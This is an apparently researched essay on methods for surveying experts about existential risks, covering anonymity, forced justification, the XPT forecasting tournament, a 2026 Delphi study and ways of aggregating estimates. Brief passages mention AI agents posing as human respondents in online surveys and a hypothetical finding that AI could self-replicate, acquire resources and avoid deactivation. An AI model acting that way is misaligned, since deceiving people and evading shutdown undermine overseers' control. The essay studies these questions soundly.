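People who worry most about AI can also misjudge what others think. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk. Someone who thinks high estimates are normal has less reason to hide a high estimate of their own, and perhaps some reason to inflate a moderate one.

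### Named and unnamed estimates of AI risk

If people lower their estimates in public, estimates published under their names should be lower than those in anonymous or confidential surveys. Aird compared Bensinger's survey results with earlier estimates from the database described above. Of twelve estimates published by one or two named authors, nine were lower than the survey's results and three were about the same or higher.

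This fits Bensinger's suspicion that optimists are more willing to speak publicly, but it is weak evidence. The twelve estimates covered different periods and kinds of disaster, and they came from people who had chosen to publish them. Aird also pointed out that three earlier surveys that did not publish respondents' names, including the 2008 Oxford survey and a round of ESPAI, had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. If anonymity were the main reason for high estimates, those surveys should have produced high estimates too.

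The third was the August 2020 poll, which went to several of the same organisations as Bensinger's. Its median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's question about AI that does not do what people intended. The 2020 question covered more causes, so its figure should have been higher. Neither organiser published names, so something other than anonymity must explain most of the gap.

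The answer options may have contributed to the lower estimates in 2020. Respondents that year chose from a list with fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger asked for a number without listing options. His pessimistic colleagues were also better represented in his survey than in the 2020 poll, but the median was still 26% among respondents who named an employer other than his.

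In Bensinger's data, the 17 respondents who named no employer gave an average of 45% on that question, and the 27 who named one gave about 37%. One would expect a gap in this direction if identifiable people lower their estimates, but it could easily be chance in such a small sample, and respondents decided for themselves whether to name an employer.

### What anonymity costs

An organiser who does not know who the respondents are has to rely on what they say about their own expertise. Michael and colleagues advertised their survey openly, and 37% of the respondents included in the results had heard about it on Twitter. The team excluded 153 of the 480 people who completed the survey because they did not report enough publications to qualify. It had no comparable way to detect anonymous respondents who exaggerated their publication record. AI Impacts avoids much of this problem by writing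 to published authors, but this means it knows who they are.

Survey respondents may not be human. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on an online survey designed for people. Respondents rated their knowledge of AI, justified the rating in writing and stated whether they had used AI tools. An AI agent can plausibly answer all of these questions, so an open link with no identity check now offers little assurance that respondents are experts, or even people.

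Joke answers matter most when scores are close. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, twelve joke votes for AI would have been enough to move it from third place to second. Organisers can catch some careless or frivolous answers without knowing respondents' names by asking questions whose answers must be consistent. One participant in the XPT recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another gave a figure below 100 for the number of people who will ever live in the future.

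People can sometimes be identified even when their names are removed. Bensinger published respondents' estimates along with their type of work and, if they had named one, their employer. He also quoted many of their comments. In organisations with only a few people working on long-term AI risk, colleagues could probably guess who had written some of the comments.

Summary figures can reveal an individual's answer. Kestin and Soares report what percentage of people raised their estimates at each level of prior knowledge, but they leave out the one person who had known nothing about the subject. The percentages for the other four groups correspond to 28 people who raised their estimates, while the total is 29, so the missing person must have raised theirs. Anyone who knows who that was can tell how they answered. Organisers can prevent this by merging small groups with larger ones before calculating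 results.

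## Requiring reasons and exchanging them

A respondent can answer a question about the chance of extinction in a few seconds by typing "5%", but some organisers also want reasons. They may require respondents to write down their reasons before submitting an answer, which is called forced justification, or show the reasons to other respondents and let everybody answer again. Written reasons help readers see how a respondent interpreted the question. Whether they also improve the answers depends on when respondents have to give them and to whom.

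### What a demand for reasons can change

Organisers who ask for reasons mainly hope that people will think longer. Someone who has to defend an estimate of 5% may realise they have never considered how an AI system would kill people on remote islands.

Requiring reasons can also favour answers that are easy to defend. Someone who fears extinction from AI can cite a well-known book that gives a numerical estimate. A vague sense that several moderate problems could together bring down civilisation is harder to justify in a paragraph, even if it comes from long experience of how institutions fail. The threat with the best-known argument may then rank higher.

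Some people will quit a survey that requires them to give reasons, especially those with little time and those whose views are hard to put into words. Suppose 1,000 people start a survey, of whom 600 put the risk from AI at 1% and 400 put it at 10%. The median is 1%. If the organiser requires a written paragraph, and half of the first group and a fifth of the second quit, 300 people remain who say 1% and 320 who say 10%. The median rises to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the people with higher estimates were more likely to quit, the median would fall or stay the same.

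### Experiments on factual judgements

Psychologists have tested the effect of requiring people to give reasons, though on much easier questions than these. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of each choice. People are usually overconfident on such questions, and well under 90% of the answers they call 90% certain are right. When participants in the first experiment had to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing, their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

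In a second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing only a supporting reason did not. People probably think of supporting reasons without prompting. Asking respondents to "please explain your answer" invites those same reasons, so an organiser might do better to ask why the estimate could be wrong.

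In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped run the XPT, reviewed research on how people think when they expect to have to justify their judgement to somebody. They concluded that this accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under rather narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reach their conclusions, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

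In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case, and those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Warning them before they read the evidence removed this effect, but warning them afterwards did not, because by then they had a view to defend. An organiser should therefore announce the requirement to give reasons at the start of a survey, although this also gives people the most time to decide not to take part.

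Accountability can also make factual judgements worse. In 1989 Tetlock and Richard Boettger had people predict students' grades from how much they studied, sometimes with irrelevant details added. The details made predictions less extreme, especially among participants who expected to justify their answers. These participants seem to have tried to use everything they had read. In a survey on extinction, the same avoidance of extreme answers could push estimates up, because a percentage that looks moderate is a high probability of extinction.

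### Experiments on opinions and choices

Other experiments tested opinions and preferences, which have no correct answer. Tetlock asked people for their views on political issues such as capital punishment. Some were told they would have to explain themselves to a person whose opinions they knew, and they shifted towards that person's position. When people did not know the other person's opinions, they gave more complex answers that weighed both sides. Respondents to a survey on existential risk can often guess what the organiser thinks, so asking them for reasons could produce conformity as easily as careful thought.

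In 1989, Itamar Simonson found that consumers who expected to justify a purchase tended to hedge by favouring products that were easy to defend, such as the middle option between a cheap basic model and an expensive good one.

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported the best-known case of giving reasons making judgements worse in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average for those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who had not, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Wilson and Schooler think that people who analyse their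 reasons focus on qualities that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. In a second study, students who analysed their choice of university courses were less likely to pick courses that former students had rated highly.

The probability of extinction is a factual question, so the work of Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff is more relevant to it than the jam study is. The jam study is more relevant to the question of which threat most deserves attention, which is partly a matter of values. The comparison is still loose, because students who tasted the jams had a direct reaction that analysis could spoil, while survey respondents have never experienced an extinction and many have no considered opinion before they see the question.

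### How the XPT collected reasons

The XPT of 2022 was an unusually large attempt to make people explain their estimates of existential risk and argue about them. Karger told 80,000 Hours that about 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament had 169 participants, only about ten of whom were specialists in nuclear risk. Karger calls the group a convenience sample.

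Refusals to take part may have shifted the results in either direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they did not want to spend time on risks they considered negligible. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the dangers.

| Stage | Teams | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Made forecasts and explained them without seeing anyone else's |
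| 2 | Superforecasters together, experts together | Compared forecasts and reasons, then revised |
| 3 | Mixed | Tried to persuade the other group, then revised |
| 4 | Mixed | Saw other teams' forecasts and revised again |

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered the main ones about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as spending on AI. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that relies on the XPT's forecasts. Together, the participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

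The organisers paid for explanations as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments, and the winners received cash prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued for rewarding explanations in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), because numbers alone persuade few people and policymakers want to know the reasoning behind them.

Paying for accuracy is difficult when the event is extinction. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

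q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected penalty is lowest when participants report the probability they believe. But if the true risk is 3% and someone says 0.4%, the mistake adds only 0.026², or about 0.0007, to an expected penalty that can range from 0 to 1. Few people would spend an extra hour on research to avoid that. Participants would also have to wait until 2100 for the result, and nobody could collect a prize if humanity went extinct.

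The organisers promised to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the shorter-range questions. For the long-range questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. Participants first gave their own estimates without payment and then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Most of the published figures are the unpaid estimates.

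Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could soon be checked. A third earned nothing for accuracy, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate and did better than the unpaid one. Forecasts about AI in 2100 can't be checked soon, however, and if superforecasters share a mistaken view, reciprocal scoring rewards everybody else for predicting the mistake.

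### What experts and superforecasters concluded

The table gives the final medians for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
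| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement says that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates is almost the same for both dangers, about eight for AI and seven for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so much of the disagreement may concern how fragile humanity is in general. Karger points out that someone who expects powerful AI may think it will make pandemics and wars more likely too, which could also explain the pattern.

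Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, and their estimate for nuclear weapons was about seven times as high. Ord, by contrast, had put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 30 times as high as that from nuclear war.

Months of argument changed the forecasts little. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their median.

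Karger says the narrowing is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but they were not, because teammates read the same arguments. The experts may have found the superforecasters persuasive, or news about AI safety during those months may have reassured them.

Dropout may also help explain why the experts moved further. According to figures quoted in a comment on the announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end. The two groups started at similar sizes, so if those rates apply to all participants, superforecasters outnumbered experts by roughly three to two by the end.

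The experts' median could also have fallen because worried experts left. Karger considers dropout a big problem for measuring changes of opinion but not for the final estimates, since the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and those who left probably would not have either. Even if that is right, the two groups may have differed from the start. Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who stayed and those who left would test this.

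The long commitment may also have affected who signed up. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts, so some of the gap in estimates could reflect involvement in that movement rather than expertise. One commenter noted that superforecasters regularly spend their free time on tournaments, but that doing so is odd for an expert. Experts who agree to take part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

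### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody could prove their forecasts for 2100 wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely expects AI to improve exponentially would also predict a fairly ordinary next two years and an extraordinary century. Karger made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that near the start of a curve it is hard to tell whether it will stay flat or shoot up.

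Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often getting feedback more than a week later, after forgetting the details. This participant had about a dozen teammates with mostly anonymous usernames, whose notes seemed hastily written, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread where people reply at different times, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that dividing people into superforecasters and experts had encouraged tribal stubbornness.

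Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, saw some good exchanges in which one person pointed out a forgotten fact and the other revised a forecast. Others were unproductive. In one type of argument, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. The expert had given a reason, as the organisers wanted, but it contained no evidence the superforecaster could examine.

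Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says the organisers told participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to discuss more. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them because he had almost forgotten that intelligent people believed this. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could understand causes and effects. After McCluskey recommended the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

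McCluskey also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small part of the group. If other teams were similar, the XPT was a weak test of whether AI specialists can persuade forecasters.

However, better discussion does not seem to be enough to produce agreement. In the institute's 2023 follow-up, sceptics and worried participants discussed only AI, with video calls and visiting experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 30. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median changed by about a fifth of its starting value, so the groups remained far apart.

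The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The best question they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The most alarming possibility for the worried group was that an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

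Karger concludes that a lack of time or understanding does not explain the disagreement, because the participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end. The 22 participants were chosen for their opposing views, so they are not typical of survey respondents, who might change their minds more easily. Forecasting results have not settled the disagreement so far either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-range accuracy in the XPT and beliefs about existential risk.

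### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts exchange reasons without arguing directly. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early version in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organiser sends them a summary of everyone's answers without names, and they may revise their own. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until answers stop changing. Hiding the names should stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and reading others' comments can reveal that two experts disagreed only because they understood a term differently.

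Experts in a Delphi study may come to agree because they find each other's reasons convincing or because they move towards the middle of the group's answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright separated these two causes in an experiment published in 1996. After making forecasts, some participants saw only a statistical summary of the group's answers, some saw other people's reasons, and some reconsidered without feedback. Those who saw reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Changes in the other two groups were larger but did not tend to improve accuracy. An exchange of reasons has therefore not necessarily failed when forecasts change little between rounds.

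### The 2026 study of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 apparently came through a public self-nomination form and outreach in professional networks.

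Of the 272 experts in the Delphi study, 214 completed all three rounds. This 21% dropout rate is less than half that of the XPT's experts. The Delphi study demanded much less of its participants, who answered three questionnaires on their own and rated only the risks they knew about. In later rounds, their earlier answers were already on the form.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was. An expert who gives the levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points has an expected severity of

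0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.35

They also rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups and industries were and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

Reasons were optional in the first round. The feedback included charts of the group's ratings, the experts' comments without names, and a summary of the comments. In the example that Saeri and colleagues published, an AI system wrote the summary of 12 comments on AI that pursues its own goals. Busy experts may well have read only the summary, so the arguments it included could have influenced their revisions.

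Saeri and colleagues do not report how much ratings changed between rounds, but some comments describe how individual experts responded. One expert raised a rating of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems after considering others' comments. Another reread the comments on unreliable AI and kept the same ratings. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort. Even exact figures on changes would therefore understate how many experts might have changed their minds if they had started with a blank form.

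For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and a certain share matched it exactly. That share is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. The standard was met by 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

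Arithmetic explains some of that contrast. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, more than half of the experts must have answered 5, so the rating always passes the 50% test and comes close to passing the 60% one. A median of 3 does not require such agreement, because the experts could have spread their answers evenly from 1 to 5. Part of the apparent agreement about extremes would therefore exist even if the discussion had persuaded nobody.

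### The final ranking and the item on AI welfare

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity, assuming nobody takes further action. The last column shows how many experts said they knew the subject.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
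| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order of these risks means very little. Different people also rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subject, and some subjects may attract more worried people than others. Among all the experts' top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities fell to joint fourth with 21.6%.

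The first and third risks also overlap. The researchers placed a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI deliberately, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also happen by accident or through an AI system's own goals.

Experts gave low ratings to AI welfare, the risk that people will mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that experts consider it unimportant. The severity scale listed ten kinds of harm, such as deaths and financial losses, and none covered harm to an AI system. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate, but many found this difficult.

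The written comments show that people understood the item differently. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that no such harm would occur, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be far worse than all factory farming so far. Another worried mainly about people making foolish decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems had feelings. Low scores from these two experts would have meant very different things, and readers could not have known this without the comments.

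Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main charts and put its ratings in a supplement. Their summary still includes it in the claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. It would have been more consistent to limit that claim to the other 23.

### An experiment on forced justification

No published study appears to isolate how requiring reasons affects a ranking of existential threats. All XPT participants had to explain their forecasts, so they could not be compared with a group that did not have to. In the first round of the Delphi study, experts chose whether to give reasons, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

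AI Impacts could test the effect in a future ESPAI by having respondents rank five threats and give a probability for each. It would divide them at random into four groups:

| Group | Task before answering |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Write at least 50 words in support of the answers they plan to give |
| C | Write at least 50 words on why those answers could be wrong |
| D | Write at least 50 words about their own research |

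Group D matters because some people will drop out if asked to write anything. A difference between A and D would mostly reflect who dropped out. If B differed from D, the likely cause would be thinking about reasons, provided that similar people dropped out of both groups. Comparing B with C would test whether the finding of Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff applies to questions about extinction.

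With about 2,700 respondents, each group would have about 675 people, giving AI Impacts roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven or eight percentage points between two groups in the share who rank AI first. Smaller effects could go undetected and still reverse the order of two closely ranked threats.

AI Impacts could find out who drops out by asking everyone to choose the threat they consider greatest before they see the writing task, then comparing the first choices of people who stayed and people who gave up. But people who have already chosen may write only to defend their choice, as Lerner and Tetlock would predict. Asking only a random half of each group for the early choice would also let AI Impacts measure that effect.

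A second step could test the effect of exchanging reasons. After everyone had answered, half the respondents would see only the group's median ranking, and the other half would see the same ranking with a few anonymous arguments for and against it. Both halves could then revise their answers. If they moved equally far towards the median, seeing the median ranking would probably be enough to explain the change.

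## Turning individual answers into one ranking

After collecting the answers, the organiser has to combine them into one ranking. Suppose five people estimate the chance that each of four threats will cause human extinction this century.

| Respondent | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |
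| D | 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| E | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 4% |

The organiser could count first choices, as the LessWrong surveys did. Nuclear war then ranks first with two votes, and the other threats get one each.

Another method gives three points to each person's top threat, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last, with tied threats sharing the points. Pandemics score highest because everyone ranks them first or second.

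The median and the mean use the percentages themselves. So does the geometric mean of odds, which is popular among forecasters. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The organiser multiplies the n respondents' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O/(1 + O)

| Method | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Climate change | Winner |
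|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Nuclear war |
| Points | 6 | 9 | 11 | 4 | Pandemic |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1% | Pandemic |
| Mean | 8.26% | 1.9% | 3% | 0.88% | AI |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.58% | 1.2% | 3% | 0.21% | Pandemic |

AI ranks first by the mean and joint last by the median. An organiser who chooses the method after seeing the answers can therefore choose which of three risks ranks first.

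Another weakness of points is that adding a threat to the list can change the order of the others. If the organiser adds nuclear terrorism and everyone ranks it just below nuclear war, nuclear war and pandemics tie at 14 points each, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

### Extreme answers, zeros and blanks

If respondent A raises their estimate for AI from 40% to 99%, the mean rises from 8% to 20%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 0.58% to 1.6%, which moves AI above nuclear war. The median, the points and the first choices stay the same.

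Very low answers barely change the mean but can sharply lower the geometric mean of odds. If E lowers the estimate for AI from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean falls from 8.26% to 8.24%. The geometric mean of odds falls to 0.04%, which puts AI in last place.

The mean moves far from the median when extreme answers are possible in only one direction. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 50% likely. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could not give a year before the survey but could choose any year up to 5000. They could also tick "never", which can count as later than any year in a median but has to be left out of a mean.

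A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers are. Organisers can leave zeros out, but then a lower answer can raise the result. If E writes 0% for AI instead of 0.1%, and the organiser drops that answer, AI's figure rises from 0.58% to 0.90%. Replacing the zero with a tiny number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. One in a million gives 0.15%, and one in a quadrillion gives 0.002%.

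Blanks can distort the ranking more than zeros. Suppose B, C and E think the danger from AI is negligible and leave the box empty. If the organiser ignores the blanks, only the answers of 40% and 1% remain, and both the mean and the median are 20.5%. AI then ranks first on the median as well, because the calculation leaves out the three people who thought the danger negligible.

### Which average to use

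One justification for the mean is that if one of the five respondents is right, and a reader has no idea which, the probability of extinction from AI is the mean, 8.26%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for this method over the geometric mean of odds. In its example, two experts say 10% and 1%, which gives a mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%.

The main objection to the mean is that the highest estimate largely determines it. Respondent A's estimate makes up 97% of AI's total in the example, so the other four estimates hardly affect the result. Answers of one in a thousand and one in a million also affect the mean almost equally, although they differ by a factor of a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference. There is some evidence that it is more accurate on forecasting questions with known answers, but that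 evidence cannot include questions about human extinction.

The median is probably best for reporting what a typical respondent thinks. A government deciding how much to spend has more reason to look at the mean, because even a one-in-five chance that A is right would matter a great deal.

The method used to combine forecasts does not always change the ranking. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, combined the forecasts of all XPT participants in several ways. The table shows the resulting annual extinction risk from 2023 to 2100. Natural causes exclude natural pandemics.

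| Method | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 830 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Median | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 107,000 | 1 in 2.1 million |

AI ranks first and natural causes last under all three methods, but the gap between them varies. The estimated risk from AI is about 14 times that from natural causes using the mean and about 200 times using the median. It equals 73% of the estimated risk from all causes using the mean, 45% using the median and 40% using the geometric mean of odds.

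Grilo left out the answers of exactly zero, which he considers unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. These were 7 of the 163 answers for AI, 10 of the 161 for nuclear war and 9 of the 159 for natural causes. Removing so few answers hardly affects the medians, but if Grilo had kept them, the geometric mean of odds would have been zero for all three threats, and he could not have ranked them.

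### Why the parts and the total need not fit

In the Oxford survey of 2008, the median probabilities of extinction from the eight listed threats add up to 17.58%. Adding them double-counts cases in which two threats would each have been enough to cause extinction. If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) = 16.4%

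Sandberg and Bostrom report a median of 19% for extinction from any cause, which is higher than the combined probability of the threats they list. Threats missing from the list, such as asteroids, could account for the difference. They would need a combined probability of about 3%, or about 4% if the figure for all wars already includes nuclear war.

But a gap of this size can appear even when no threats are missing, because the medians for separate threats need not add up to the median of the respondents' totals, even if every respondent is consistent. Suppose the four threats in the five-person example are the only ones, and that no two can happen together. The respondents' totals are then 43.6%, 7.2%, 7.2%, 4.6% and 7.6%, with a median of 7.2%, but the medians for the separate threats add up to only 3.7%. The four separate means do add up to the mean of the totals, 14.04%.

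The 19% is therefore not evidence that the Oxford respondents contradicted themselves, and a reader can't subtract 17.58% from it to find the risk from everything else. Sandberg and Bostrom could have checked consistency by comparing each person's total with that person's answers for the separate threats.

### The spread behind the XPT medians

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero answer. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Based on Grilo's figures, non-zero estimates among all participants ranged from about 1 in 100 billion to about 92%.

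A few eccentric answers could produce such a range, so leaving out the top and bottom 5% is more informative. The highest remaining estimate of the yearly risk from AI is still about 490,000 times the lowest. For nuclear war the ratio is about 5,800. The choice of averaging method changes the result by a factor of about 22 for either threat, so it matters far less than the choice of whose answer to believe.

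Readers can miss this disagreement if they see only a median and its confidence interval. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the intervals for extinction from any cause looked narrow. For superforecasters, the upper limit was twice the lower. Others explained that the interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how much people disagree or how unsure each of them is.

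With 90 answers sorted from lowest to highest, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the 36th answer to the 55th. The lowest 35 and highest 35 answers could be far more extreme without changing it. Forecasters also tend to choose round numbers, so many answers near the middle are identical, which narrows the interval further.

### Why a ranking can be steadier than the probabilities

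XPT participants' estimates for different threats are correlated, and the simplest explanation is that each person has a general level of pessimism that multiplies all their estimates. One forecaster might put extinction from AI at 1%, from nuclear war at 0.1% and from natural causes at 0.01%, while another gives figures a thousand times lower for all three. Both rank the threats in the same order, even though they disagree about how much danger humanity is in.

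Real estimates correlate less than perfectly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates for each of two threats, measured in orders of magnitude, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The gap between a person's two estimates then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose σ is 2, the average respondent considers AI ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the gaps follow a bell curve. If the two estimates are unrelated (ρ = 0), the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude, and about 64% of people put AI above nuclear war. If ρ is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 and about 87% do. The estimates for each threat are just as widely spread in both cases.

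General pessimism does not fully explain how the experts' answers differed from the superforecasters' in the XPT. Karger told 80,000 Hours that both groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes by 2100, about 0.004%. If the experts had rated every risk eight times as high as the superforecasters did, their figure would have been about 0.03%. Karger suggests that the groups agreed because there is a long record of events such as asteroid impacts. As a result, although both groups put AI first, its median probability was about 90 times that of natural causes among superforecasters and about 750 times among experts.

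Grilo also compared optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. AI outranks nuclear war at the median and among the highest estimates, but at the fifth percentile the estimate for nuclear war is about seven times that for AI. Grilo sorted the answers for each threat separately, so the two low estimates may come from different people and do not show that optimists fear nuclear war more than AI. To find out how stable individual rankings are, someone would have to count how many participants put AI above nuclear war in their own answers.

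### How certain a rank is

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, endorse the view that "no ranking should be unaccompanied by a measure of its authority". The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on who happened to answer. The researcher draws completed questionnaires at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people appear several times and others not at all. The researcher ranks the threats again using this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times.

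It is important to draw whole questionnaires and not separate answers, since this preserves the correlation between each person's estimates. The five-person example gives these results:

| Method | Original winner | New samples in which it wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Nuclear war | 39% |
| Median | Pandemic | 57% |
| Mean | AI | 67% |

AI ranks first by mean when, and only when, the new sample includes respondent A at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

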